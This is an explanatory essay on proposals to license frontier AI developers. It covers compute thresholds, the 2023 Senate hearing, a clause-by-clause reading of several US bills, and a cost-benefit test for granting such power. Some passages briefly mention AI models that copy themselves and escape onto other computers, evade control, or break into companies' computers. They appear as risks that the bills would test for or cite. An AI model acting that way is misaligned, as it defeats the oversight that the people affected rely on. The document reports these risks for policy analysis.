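# Giving an agency the power to license AI developers: what would justify it and how it could overreach

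## What it means to license the creation of AI

If AI developers were licensed, they would need a licence from a government agency before building or releasing the most capable AI systems. The agency could refuse the licence or revoke it later. Governments already license banks, pilots, power plants and bars. The proposals for AI mainly target frontier models, which are general-purpose models about as capable as the best in existence, or more so. Examples include the models behind ChatGPT and Claude.

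Someone judging such a proposal has to ask what would have to be true about AI to justify giving a government this power, and what could go wrong once an agency has it. Answering one question doesn't settle the other. AI might be as dangerous as the supporters of licensing believe, and the agency might still work too slowly, end up serving the firms it oversees, or give a president a way to punish a company he dislikes. Or the agency might use its power with restraint, but AI might pose very little danger for it to prevent.

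### A licence and the milder tools

In 1552 the English Parliament, worried about "abuses and disorders" in alehouses, required anyone who kept one to hold a licence. Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (2024), an essay by a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), uses the case to show two features of licensing. A licence keeps everyone without one out of the trade. It also imposes duties on the holder, and the alehouse keeper's duties extended to how his customers behaved. The second feature applies fairly directly to AI, because much of the harm people fear would come from users.

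Four other tools often appear in the same bills as licences and are easy to confuse with them. Registration puts someone on a list but doesn't involve permission, as when a registrar records a birth. Disclosure requires someone to reveal facts, such as the ingredients in a jar of sauce, and leaves readers to judge them. In an audit, an outsider checks whether the facts are true or the rules were kept, as when a tax inspector goes through a shop's receipts. Liability means paying for harm after it happens. A supermarket has to compensate a customer who slips on its wet floor, but it doesn't have to prove beforehand that the floor is dry.

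Under any of those four tools, a developer may go ahead unless somebody stops it. Under a licence, it must wait for approval, so an understaffed or reluctant agency stops the work just by failing to answer. A licence also tends to shift the burden of proof from the government, which would normally have to show that a model is dangerous, to the developer, which has to show that its model is safe.

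*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) lists the options from mildest to most severe: voluntary certification, a supervisory authority that can investigate, name and fine offenders, and licensing, which it calls a "more anticipatory, preventative approach". Licensing adds a check before anything has gone wrong, but the steps are otherwise less distinct than this list suggests. A supervisor can also shut people out of a market that needs no licence to enter. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, for example, can bar someone from serving as a director of a listed company.

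### Licensing a company, a person or a product

Governments license companies, such as banks, and people, such as drivers. They also approve individual products, such as a new drug or airliner design, and the manufacturer must seek approval again for the next one. The toy Tickle Me Elmo likewise had to meet FCC standards before it could be sold, because it emitted a weak radio signal.

The choice between licensing companies and approving products matters a good deal for AI. An agency that licenses a company judges whether the firm is competent and careful, and the firm can then train one model after another. Under product approval, the agency judges each model. *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed design for such a scheme, uses the term "approval regulation" for the version in which permission depends on experiments that demonstrate the product's safety. The applicant usually runs those tests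 and submits the results.

An AI model is hard to license as a product because it can change after approval. Customers can fine-tune a released model by training it further on their own data, or connect it to a search engine or other software. Anderljung and colleagues describe how users improved a model's answers just by adding "Let's think step by step" to the question. A law that licenses models therefore has to define how much change makes a new model. Licensing companies instead avoids this problem, but no particular model is then examined closely. None of the main proposals of 2023 would have licensed individual engineers the way states license doctors.

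### How a frontier model comes about, and why rules count computation

A language model starts as a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, that initially do nothing useful. In training, the model processes enormous amounts of text and predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. After each batch of predictions, the training program adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Thousands of specialised chips repeat this for weeks or months. The developer then trains the model further to follow instructions and to refuse some requests. The finished model is in effect a file of numbers, and *Certified Safe* points out that stealing the file is as good as training the model, without paying for the training.

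The amount of arithmetic in all this, usually called compute, can be estimated in advance. For a standard design the rule of thumb is

$$C \approx 6ND,$$

where $N$ is the number of weights and $D$ the number of tokens in the training text. A model with a trillion weights and 17 trillion tokens needs about $6 \times 10^{12} \times 1.7 \times 10^{13}$ operations, or roughly $10^{26}$. One chip that sustains $4 \times 10^{14}$ operations a second would take about 8,000 years over it. With 32,000 such chips the job takes three months.

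That arithmetic is why lawmakers turn to a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a rule applies. A developer needs to know before training starts whether it must apply for permission. There is no model to test at that point, but the developer can estimate the compute from its plans, budget and chips. Compute also tracks capability reasonably well on average, and a high threshold exempts small firms and universities because they cannot afford to reach it. Anderljung and colleagues suggested a compute threshold as a first filter and mentioned $10^{26}$ operations, which was perhaps more than any model trained by 2023 had used.

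However, compute is a crude measure of danger. A model's overall error falls smoothly as training grows, but particular skills, such as unscrambling words, have sometimes appeared abruptly (researchers dispute how real these jumps are). Better data or algorithms can produce the same ability with less computation. Small specialised models can also be dangerous. Anderljung and colleagues cite a drug-discovery system that generated over 40,000 candidate molecules, including known chemical weapons, when researchers set it to seek toxicity. Anderljung and colleagues deliberately left such narrow models to other laws. A fixed threshold also becomes outdated quickly. *Certified Safe* put the growth of training compute at more than fourfold a year, or at least 64-fold in three years, so a threshold that no model reaches when a law passes may soon cover models far behind the frontier.

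A threshold can trigger a reporting requirement instead of a licence requirement. President Biden's 2023 executive order used one to decide which developers had to report to the government, and those developers could keep training while they reported.

### Where permission could come in

The earliest point at which an agency could exercise control is the purchase of chips. The United States already does this to some extent, having restricted exports of advanced AI chips since 2022. Chips are physical and expensive, which makes them easier to track than software. But the seller cannot know what the buyer will train on them, or whether the buyer will train anything.

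A development licence applies at the next stage, before training. Under the scheme in *Certified Safe*, a firm planning a training run above the threshold would give the agency details of the model, a timeline, estimates of how the model's abilities would grow, and proof of the agreed safety and security measures. The agency would judge the plan and these measures, since the model would not exist yet. Anderljung and colleagues give two main reasons for stepping in this early: thieves can steal an unreleased model, and a developer may never intend to release it.

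That second reason concerns internal use. Between the end of training and the public launch, staff and hired testers work with the model, and a firm could keep its best model to itself and sell only what the model invents. A law that covers only public release would not apply to any of this. *Certified Safe* lists unsanctioned deployment, for instance inside the company, first among the five challenges to its proposal.

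A deployment licence is the permission a developer needs before releasing a finished model to users. By this stage the agency has a model to test. In the *Certified Safe* scheme, the agency sets requirements during training and the applicant designs an experiment for each one. After training, whether the model may be released, and on what conditions, depends on the results. If the developer keeps the weights on its own machines and gives customers access through a website, the agency can still reverse its decision after release, because the developer can switch the model off.

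Anyone can download and run the trained parameters of an open-weight model. Withdrawing a licence does nothing to copies on other people's computers, so control depends almost entirely on the decision made before release. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within a week people had posted them on several public sites. The Brookings essay expects "pirate AI" by analogy with pirate radio. It describes an illegal station, closed down by the FCC, that consisted of a laptop and an off-the-shelf transmitter in a Brooklyn attic. Anderljung and colleagues acknowledge that open weights lower costs and let academics study large models and hold developers to account. They suggested holding back potentially dangerous frontier models until the developer can show that release is safe.

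### How the idea entered politics

Academics and AI companies had discussed licensing before, but it became a political proposal on 16 May 2023, when Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, testified to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee. In the exchange that made the news, recorded in the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 118-037*, Senator John Kennedy asked the witnesses to assume that many members of Congress did not understand AI, that Congress might therefore regulate it harmfully, and that some people in the field might use it to "kill all of us". He then asked what rules they would make if they were king or queen for a day.

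Altman first proposed an agency that would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and would be able to revoke the licence. He also proposed audits by independent experts and safety tests that a model would have to pass before deployment, such as a test of whether it can copy itself and escape onto other computers. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and frequent critic of the industry, wanted an agency that could recall products and a safety review like the one the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gives to drugs, in which the developer has to show that benefits outweigh harms. Christina Montgomery of IBM disagreed with both. She argued for rules on particular uses of AI, such as in elections, and said that existing regulators should act now on the risks already present.

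Later in the questioning, Kennedy asked whether anyone was qualified to run such an agency, and Altman offered to send him recommendations. The offer was polite, but it is also how an industry comes to staff its own regulator. Senator Mazie Hirono then said she could not picture a licensing scheme for such a vast technology, and Altman replied that he did not want one for "what these models are capable of today". He had in mind artificial general intelligence, AI that could match people across most kinds of work, which he thought might take a long time.

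Early reactions were split. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, praised Altman warmly. *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI*, an article in the newsletter Understanding AI, said the plan "isn't ready for prime time".

Anderljung and colleagues published the most careful early account of the idea that summer. Some of them worked for firms that would need the licences, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, while others came from universities and think tanks. Not all of them endorsed every claim in the paper. They held that licensing is justified only for the highest-risk AI activities, where evidence points to possible large-scale harm and other regulation looks inadequate. They thought the burden might well be excessive for the models of 2023. But treating AI like other high-risk industries might become warranted if later models could threaten public safety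 above "a high threshold of severity", which they did not specify. They also warned that rules could become fixed too early, safety researchers could face extra work, officials could know less than the companies they regulate, and established firms could gain an advantage.

In September 2023 Blumenthal and Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, put licensing first in a short outline for a law, reproduced as *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023) in AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents. An independent body would license companies that develop models like GPT-4, then OpenAI's best, and companies whose models have high-risk uses such as facial recognition. This group is much wider than the makers of frontier models. To keep a licence, a company would have to manage risks, test before deployment and report serious incidents. The outline also includes registration, audits, public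 disclosure and a right for injured people to sue. It blurs the line between licensing and registration, because the first requirement under the heading of a licensing regime is that companies "register". It also leaves open whether companies would need permission before training or only before release.

The sharpest early criticism of Altman's proposal came from a former chairman of the FCC, which oversees more than three million licences to use the airwaves. He wrote in the Brookings essay that broadcasters had gradually weakened the public duties attached to their licences while keeping the protection from competitors. He agreed with two of the three parts of Altman's proposal, the new agency and the standards, but he would apply them to everyone who offers AI and drop the licence.

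Altman had moved away from the idea by May 2025, when he returned to the Senate and asked for "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down" (Fortune, 2025). As of early December 2026, Congress has not required a licence to train or release AI models. In September, Republican senators blocked efforts to fast-track two AI safety bills, and AI executives signed a voluntary safety accord with President Trump (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). A Senate draft would go further and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Democrats will control the next Congress after winning both chambers in November (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

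## Identify the powers a proposal would grant

Two bills that both promise to license AI can give officials very different powers, and neither the title nor the press release is much of a guide. It helps to put the same eight questions to every bill:

- What triggers the duty: an amount of computation, a sum of money, something the model can do, or the use people make of it?
- What standard must the applicant meet?
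- Who decides, and by when?
- What happens if the agency never answers?
- What may officials do in an emergency, and for how long?
- What are the penalties, and can individuals go to prison?
- Who pays for the agency?
- Where can an applicant appeal against a refusal?

The answers can be far apart in the text, and some are in unlikely places. In one of the bills below, the power to suspend a company's licence overnight is the tenth item in a list of duties that also includes designing the application forms.

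### A wide trigger and a narrow one

That bill is A03356, the New York State Assembly's *Advanced Artificial Intelligence Licensing Act* (2025). Its definitions are very broad, although its opening findings warn against burdensome rules and recommend "non-intrusive safeguards". An advanced AI system is any software that autonomously performs functions "traditionally requiring human intelligence". High-risk systems need a licence, including those that score credit, store patient records, profile people for advertising or help a government agency make decisions. The amount of computation doesn't matter, so a program that sorts a small clinic's records might need a licence. If the code is public, the bill treats the website that hosts it as the operator, so a site with thousands of free programs could need licences for other people's work.

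New York's Department of State would have "discretion to issue or refuse to issue any license". An advisory council, including four members from the AI industry, could recommend a decision but not impose one. In an emergency, the department could suspend a licence before holding proceedings. It could also seize services, issue a stop order or "take any other action necessary" to enforce the law. Licence fees would have to cover at least the full cost of running the scheme. Where the bill names no other penalty, an offender would owe up to the amount it gained or the damage it did, whichever is greater. Applicants would appeal decisions to the same department that made them.

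The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, which Mitt Romney and four other U.S. senators introduced that December, has a much narrower trigger. It covers models that take more than $10^{26}$ operations to train, are available to people in the United States, and are either general-purpose or designed for fields such as biology, nuclear development or hacking. A new AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department would review these models before deployment, but only for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber threats. The president would choose the office's head, who must have a background in national security, and the Senate would have to confirm the choice. Congress would fund the office and keep control of the definition of covered models, since the Commerce Secretary could only recommend changes to it.

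A developer can easily tell whether the Senate bill applies to it, but would struggle to tell whether New York's does. The Senate bill's clear scope comes with a gap in coverage. It defines deployment as giving access to a model outside the developer's custody, so purely internal use would apparently escape the review. The bill is now defunct, according to the policy archive AGORA.

### The Responsible Advanced AI Act, clause by clause

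In April 2024 the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, published one of the most detailed proposals for licensing AI developers. Its *Model Legislation to Ensure Safer and Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence* contains a complete draft of a bill, the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act, for members of Congress to adopt. *A New Bill Offer Has Arrived*, a long and broadly sympathetic commentary, goes through the bill section by section.

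Section 3 sorts AI systems into tiers. A system trained with fewer than $10^{24}$ operations starts out as low-concern, and its developer has no obligations. A system above that threshold, which is one hundredth of the Senate bill's, is medium-concern. It becomes high-concern if any of its abilities could pose a major security risk, or if its abilities are at or very near the frontier.

Under section 7, the developer of a medium-concern system registers its training plan in advance, including the location, the purpose and the maximum amount of computation. It then tests the model every month. If the model scores 80% on any of a set of benchmarks, the system now counts as high-concern and needs permits, so training has to stop.

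Section 8 creates four permits for high-concern systems, covering the hardware, training, possession of the weights and deployment. A hardware permit covers one collection of chips, and a deployment permit covers one version of a model and one set of users. Anyone who substantially changes any of these has to apply again. A training permit covers only the features named in the application, and according to the commentary, it is hard to tell whether even a new button in a chatbot's interface would count as a feature. Systems that already exist are exempt. Developers of specialised tools such as fraud detectors could use a fast-track form of less than two pages.

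Under the draft, officials score each application. There is no list of requirements that entitles an applicant to a permit once it has met them. For a training permit, officials consider whether the developer has stated the model's maximum intended abilities and explained why those are safe, and whether it has a theory that predicts how the abilities will develop. They also consider what the developer will do if the prediction fails and how it will stop the model from escaping during training. For deployment, they want evidence that the model is "robustly aligned" (roughly, that it behaves as intended even in unusual conditions) and a plan for shutting it down. They may demand outside audits, limits on computation or insurance. They also score the applicant's own "resources, abilities, reputation and willingness" to carry out its plans.

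Scoring a firm's reputation gives officials a lot of discretion. The commentary warns that an administration could use that discretion to deny Elon Musk a permit or to lock out newcomers. But it also makes a good case for some discretion. Developers can game almost any fixed checklist, so if officials aren't allowed to consider whether a firm is acting in bad faith, the checklist has to be much stricter for everybody. The commentary proposes turning more of the scored items into hard requirements. That looks feasible for protecting weights against theft, where officials can test a firm's defences, but it's much harder for a theory of how a model's abilities will grow.

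Subsection 8(k) requires officials to consider the benefits of open-weight models as well as the risks, and rules out automatic decisions. But these models would score poorly because their developers can't trace the users, keep the model out of particular countries, prevent later modifications or switch it off, and users can train away its safeguards. According to the commentary, an open-weight model would fail five of the eight considerations for deployment. The draft doesn't ban such models, but an official who applied it faithfully would probably refuse nearly all of those in the high-concern tier.

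Section 9 adds a tier of "extremely high-concern" systems without defining it, so Congress would vote on the section without knowing which systems it covers. The agency would have 12 months to write the definition and 30 months to set the requirements for deployment. In setting those requirements, it would consider whether the developer has mathematical proofs that the system is aligned, and whether the system is inherently unable to help with weapons of mass destruction. According to the commentary, it is doubtful that any system powerful enough to belong in this tier could pass, which would make the section close to a ban.

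Three randomly chosen people, called "AI Judges", would decide each application within 60 days with the help of technical evaluators. The draft allows for the possibility that the agency will lack the capacity to meet this deadline. A deadline protects an applicant only if missing it has a consequence, such as automatic approval or a right to go straight to court, and the commentary mentions none.

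After a refusal, the firm can go to an appeal board, which may consider the case afresh, and then to the courts. The commentary argues that this is backwards. Criminal law gives defendants several chances because the worst error is to punish an innocent person, whereas here the worst error is to approve a dangerous model. That argument assumes that most of the models before the panel are dangerous. If most are harmless, wrongful refusals will be the more common mistake, and random panels will probably make quite a few of them. The draft does create some pressure toward caution. Jules Robins, a reader quoted in the commentary, noticed that a second official inside the agency would have legal standing to challenge a head who wasn't cautious enough.

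Section 15 sets heavy penalties. A person who trains a model after the agency has refused a permit, knowingly breaks a permit's conditions, lies on an application or defies an emergency order commits a felony, punishable by 10 to 25 years in prison. Using or improving a frontier model without ever having applied is only a misdemeanour, punishable by six months to a year. This is odd, because a developer who expects a refusal but plans to go ahead anyway would risk a lighter sentence by not applying. Section 14 makes developers strictly liable for harm, so they pay even if they weren't careless, and victims can sue them directly.

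Under section 16 the president could declare an AI emergency for up to a year, and only Congress could extend it. During that time the government could suspend permits, seize model weights, restrict access to hardware or impose a general moratorium. It could also take any other action consistent with the statute that the agency's head, the administrator, considered necessary against an imminent major security risk. The commentary expresses dislike of emergency powers but argues that waiting for Congress to pass a law would be inadequate if a president believed that an AI system was about to cause a catastrophe.

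### Chilson's attack and Green-Lowe's reply

The technology policy writer Neil Chilson attacked the draft in Reason's *The Authoritarian Side of Effective Altruism Comes for AI*. He called it "shocking in its authoritarianism" and noted that it had no sponsor in Congress. He also pointed out powers that a quick reader could miss. Buying, selling or giving away a single covered chip without the right form would be a crime. In an emergency, guards could remove people from buildings and take over equipment, and the administrator could call on the FBI and federal marshals. Fees and fines would fund the agency, which would give it a reason to impose them and make it less dependent on Congress.

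Chilson also found that the administrator could update the rules but would have difficulty loosening them. The commentary describes the same tendency in section 8, where the yearly review covers whether the thresholds are adequate but not whether they are still necessary. Firms could still go to court, but Chilson added that the draft shortens the time for appeals and tries to narrow the grounds on which courts can review the agency.

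In *Letter to the Editor of Reason Magazine*, Jason Green-Lowe (2024), the center's executive director, called Chilson's account "deeply misleading". He disputed three points, and the draft's clauses help assess two of them. Chilson had written that the agency would govern AI for weather forecasting, and Green-Lowe answered that the draft explicitly exempts it. According to the commentary, weather forecasting is on the list for the fast-track form. Developers would therefore still have to fill in a form, which is a light burden but not an exemption.

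Chilson had also written that open-source projects would have to verify every user's identity and check that each has a "legitimate, pro-social interest". Green-Lowe called this false. He pointed out that open-source developers would pay no application fees and that regulators would have to treat them fairly, but neither point concerns identity checks. Officials would score applications to hold weights partly on whether the applicant knows its customers' real identities. Chilson may have overstated this by calling it a requirement, but a project that ignored it would lose points.

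The third dispute was over how long the agency could halt the industry without the president's approval. Chilson wrote that the administrator could shut down all frontier AI work for six months "on his own authority". Green-Lowe replied that the powers would lapse after two months without presidential approval. Neither quotes the clause, so their exchange doesn't settle the dispute, and the one-year limit in section 16 applies to a separate power held by the president. Both figures could be right if an order ran for six months but expired after two unless the president confirmed it. Even Green-Lowe, who defends the draft, accepts that one appointed official could stop the industry for two months before anyone else had to agree. Neither writer addresses another important question, whether the administrator could issue a new order the day after the old one lapsed.

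A year later the group published a milder version, the Responsible AI Act of 2025. As the Center for AI Policy (2025) describes it, the new draft exempts narrow AI with limited applications and any developer that spends less than $1 billion on training. Independent auditors would have to confirm that a model's safeguards were adequate. A Frontier AI Administration would review their findings and could demand further safeguards before it issued a deployment permit. The announcement mentions no other kind of permit for developers, though data centres would have to meet security standards and know who their customers are. Emergency powers remain, but the government would compensate innocent parties. These changes address the complaint about breadth quite well, but they do less to limit the agency's discretion, because it could still demand more safeguards after the auditors were satisfied.

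### The bills of 2026

A bill announced by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar on 3 September 2026 would go well beyond licensing. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had rules and a process for reviewing models. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, cites recent cases of AI systems breaking into other companies' computers.

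*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, defines superintelligence to include any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. That is wider than the announcement's description of systems that "surpass human intelligence", and wider than what most readers will take the word to mean, which is something far cleverer than people. A second part of the definition covers systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, for instance by overthrowing the US government. The best models of late 2026 already match skilled people at many kinds of written and technical work, so a prosecutor could argue that the first part applies to them now. A court would then have to decide how many domains or tasks make up a "broad range".

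The pause would last until the new cabinet-level agency was running and had finished its rules, and the sponsors' summary sets no date for that. Under most laws, companies can carry on until the regulator finishes its rules, but here delay would extend the pause. A president who wanted to stop AI development could set up the agency slowly, or Congress could underfund it. Once running, the agency would monitor frontier systems at every stage and supervise the removal of dangerous abilities and the destruction of any superintelligence. People who broke the ban or the pause would face up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face the "corporate death penalty", a phrase that usually means dissolution.

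Three other bills had been proposed by early December. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare them in *The strongest AI bills yet*, an issue of the newsletter Transformer. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. They differ mainly in who tests the models and what happens if the government does nothing.

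Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which Targeted News Service lists as introduced on 3 December, is the one proposal that clearly requires a licence. A developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model, so it could not release the model if it received no answer. Independent organisations, rather than the government, would do the verification. Hashim and his co-authors think the bill would in effect write the Trump administration's current practice into law.

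The SAFE AI Act is so far only a discussion draft. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs published an outline on 19 November in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), promising civil penalties and "targeted emergency authority" against models that pose a serious and immediate danger. Celeste Maloy, one of its sponsors, is a Republican, which makes the draft the only bipartisan one of the three proposals. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test each model before release or even internal use, which would close the gap in the 2024 Senate bill. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. This power is in principle a veto rather than a licence, since the Secretary has to act to stop a release, but a shortage of evaluators could still delay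 a launch.

The draft's most unusual power would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, require companies to set and keep to limits on how fast their models' abilities grow or on what goes into developing them. CAISI could also require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues think CAISI could use these powers to ban fully automated AI research, in which AI systems develop their successors without people. Most of the other powers in these bills depend on someone finding fault with a particular model, but a limit on growth would apply even to a company whose models had all passed their tests. Supporters will see that as the purpose of the limit, because testing today's model reveals little about one that arrives three generations later. But the power would also let CAISI decide how quickly an industry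 may advance, and the draft's critics will want to know what evidence CAISI would need before using it.

Hashim and his co-authors call SAFE the strongest of the three and think timing is its biggest problem. The Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, but most of the other measures would start only after 18 months. Until then, the government would have its bluntest power without the standards and evaluators that should guide its use.

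The FRONTIER Act began as a bill by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. According to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, it was introduced on 23 July, seven weeks after the discussion draft. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists that version as pending in committee. Trahan has since revised it, so far without Obernolte, and the new version no longer overrides state laws. It's the least prescriptive of the three and has no binding federal safety standards.

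The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require independent verification organisations to hold a federal licence to assess the largest developers. A verifier would lose its licence if models it had verified proved to carry too much catastrophic risk, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. This gives the verifier a strong reason not to be lenient. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. The incident must have one of a few listed causes, such as a model helping with a weapon or evading control. A developer's precautions are good enough if the model's expected benefits outweigh that risk.

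*FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, describes the regulator's power to make rules as "narrow", which is accurate for thresholds. The new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could raise the thresholds but never lower them, the reverse of the Center for AI Policy's approach. The limit protects small firms from a gradual extension of the law, but the regulator would have to go back to Congress if smaller models became dangerous. The emergency power is much broader. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* reports that the Commerce Secretary could order a developer to suspend or restrict its models, even for internal use.

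The table sets the proposals side by side.

| Proposal | What it covers | When the developer needs permission or a review | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Advanced AI Act (2024) | Models with dangerous or near-frontier abilities; registration from $10^{24}$ operations | For hardware, training, holding the weights and release | Panel of three judges in a new agency |
| Senate bill for a Safety Review Office (2024) | General-purpose or weapons-relevant models above $10^{26}$ operations | Before release | Under Secretary of Commerce |
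| New York A03356 (2025) | "High-risk" software of any size | Before operating, and for development if the rules require it | New York Department of State |
| Responsible AI Act (2025) | General-purpose models, if the developer spends at least $1 billion on training | Before release, after an independent audit | New federal AI agency |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (2026) | Advanced AI; human-level systems banned | No advanced development until the rules exist | New cabinet-level agency |
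| MONITOR Act (2026) | Advanced models | Before release | New regulator in the Commerce Department |
| SAFE AI Act draft (2026) | Frontier models | Tests before internal use and before release | CAISI and the Commerce Secretary |
| FRONTIER Act (July 2026 text) | Models above $10^{26}$ operations; most duties only for large firms | None; outside verifiers assess the largest firms | Licensed verifiers; the Commerce Secretary in an emergency |

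### A 40-person firm plans a training run

Suppose a firm with 40 employees and hardly any revenue wants to train a general-purpose model with $2 \times 10^{26}$ operations. It rents 32,000 chips for six months. At an assumed $2 per chip per hour, the run costs about $280 million. The model would be good but probably some way behind the best models of late 2026.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would stop the firm earliest. If the run counted as advanced development, the firm couldn't start until the new agency had its rules in place, and employees who went ahead anyway would risk prison. The statute would forbid the run during this pause, so no official would need to examine the plan. After the pause, the firm would have to go through the agency's review, and the ban would still apply if the finished model matched people across a broad enough range of tasks.

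Under the 2024 model bill, the firm could probably begin by registering, since it has no high-concern system yet. It would test the model each month. AI has improved so much since 2024 that the model might well score 80% on one of the benchmarks before the run ended. Training would then have to stop while the firm applied for a permit. If the judges took their full 60 days, the idle chips would cost the firm about $92 million, a third of its budget for the run, even if the firm got the permit. It would need two more permits, one to keep the weights and one to release the model. The panel could stop the firm at each of these points, and the administrator or the president could stop it in an emergency. The same group's 2025 draft wouldn't require a permit, because the firm spends far less than $1 billion.

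The SAFE AI draft would change little for the first 18 months, apart from the risk of an emergency order from the Commerce Secretary. After that, if the model counted as a frontier model, government evaluators would test it before the firm's own staff could use it. Even a small team of resident evaluators would be noticeable at a company of 40 people. CAISI might also have limited computation in advance, in which case the firm would have to shrink the run before starting it.

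Under the MONITOR Act, the firm could train its model before asking for approval, again assuming the model was advanced enough to fall under the law. It would have spent the $280 million before an official decided whether it could sell the model. The 2024 Senate bill would also have put its review just before release, and the run is clearly above that bill's threshold. This timing spares the firm a wait at the start but makes a refusal much more expensive. Investors may well ask for some assurance before they pay for the chips.

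The New York bill would apply regardless of the size of the training run. Its list of high-risk systems includes those designed to influence healthcare or financial systems "directly or indirectly, on purpose or without purpose", which would probably cover a general-purpose assistant. The firm would need a licence to operate in the state, and the Department of State could refuse the licence or suspend it overnight.

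The July version of the FRONTIER Act would require the least of the firm. With more than $10^{26}$ operations it would be a "frontier developer", but only a "large" one would have to publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly audit. A large developer has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past three years. Assessment by a licensed verifier would be required only from $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. Because a developer must meet both the revenue and spending thresholds, a company could also spend $20 billion on a model it never sold and need no framework or audit, as long as its revenue and that of its affiliates stayed under $50 million. The Commerce Secretary's emergency orders would be the main check on such a company, and the Secretary would have to find out about the danger without the framework and audits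 required of larger sellers.

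## Set the standard of proof before granting the power

Most of these bills would let an official stop a company that hasn't yet harmed anyone. A sponsor who wants that power has to show that the possible harm is grave and likely enough to worry about, that a licence would reduce it, and that the reduction would outweigh the lost benefits and the damage officials might do with the power. Public argument mostly concerns how likely a disaster is, but agreement on that wouldn't settle the other points, because a licence might do nothing to reduce a real danger.

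### The threshold, with numbers

A single inequality covers all four claims:

$$p \times L \times r > C + E$$

Here $p$ is the chance of a catastrophe if there is no licence, $L$ is the loss it would cause, and $r$ is the share of that expected loss that a licence would prevent. $C$ is the cost of delay, including medicines and software that arrive late or never. $E$ is the expected cost of abuse, meaning the chance that officials misuse the power multiplied by the damage if they do. All the figures must cover the same period, for instance the law's first ten years, and deaths have to go into $L$ at some price. Rearranging gives the lowest probability that would justify a licence:

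$$p > \frac{C + E}{r \times L}$$

In an invented example, a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion, roughly a third of what the US economy produces in a year. A licence would prevent a fifth of the risk, and delay and abuse would cost $50 billion each. Then $p$ must exceed $100 billion divided by $2 trillion, or 5%. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | $L$ | $r$ | $C + E$ | $p$ must exceed |
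|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | $10 trillion | 0.2 | $100 billion | 5% |
| The licence prevents a tenth as much | $10 trillion | 0.02 | $100 billion | 50% |
| The catastrophe is ten times worse | $100 trillion | 0.2 | $100 billion | 0.5% |
| Abuse costs ten times as much | $10 trillion | 0.2 | $550 billion | 27.5% |
| The licence prevents almost nothing | $10 trillion | 0.005 | $100 billion | 200%, which is impossible |

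A claim with a 5% chance of being true would lose in any court, even in a civil case, where the plaintiff only has to show that it is more likely true than not. A legislature can reasonably act on a lower probability than a court, just as a family insures a house that will almost certainly never burn down. But no single figure suits every proposal, because the right one depends partly on how well the licence would work. Anderljung and colleagues could hardly have put a figure on their "high threshold of severity" without estimating that too.

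Two senators could agree that $p$ is 10% and still vote differently because they disagree about how much of the risk a licence would prevent. Better forecasts of disaster wouldn't settle that disagreement. If one senator thinks a licence would prevent a fifth of the risk, she would value it at $200 billion, twice its cost. The other may expect stolen models, foreign developers and ordinary official mistakes to reduce that to a fiftieth, so he would value it at $20 billion, less than it costs.

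$r$ could even be negative. In *Rules for Robots*, the Competitive Enterprise Institute's free-market framework for judging AI regulation, the economist James Broughel warns that a pause or ban could hold back well-meaning developers and give malicious ones an advantage. If a licence did that, a higher $p$ would weaken the case for it.

Lawmakers should also credit a licence only with what it adds to a milder rule. Suppose that registration and audits would prevent 15% of the risk for $20 billion, and a licence would prevent 20% for $100 billion. The extra 5 points cost $80 billion, so the licence is the better choice only if $p$ exceeds 16%. Broughel would have lawmakers first demonstrate a problem and define success, then compare alternatives in this way, starting with no action. He takes these steps from the procedures that US agencies already follow for major rules.

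$E$ depends heavily on who is in office. Under the same statute, someone might put it at $5 billion with a president she trusts and $500 billion with the next one. Because the law will probably outlast both presidencies, she should average her estimates over everyone likely to hold the power. $E$ also tends to rise with $r$, because the discretion that helps officials stop a dishonest developer also helps them punish a company the president dislikes.

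### When nobody knows the odds

All of this assumes that someone can estimate $p$, which may be impossible for a kind of disaster that has never happened. The best-known rule for that situation is the precautionary principle from environmental law, which roughly means "better safe than sorry."

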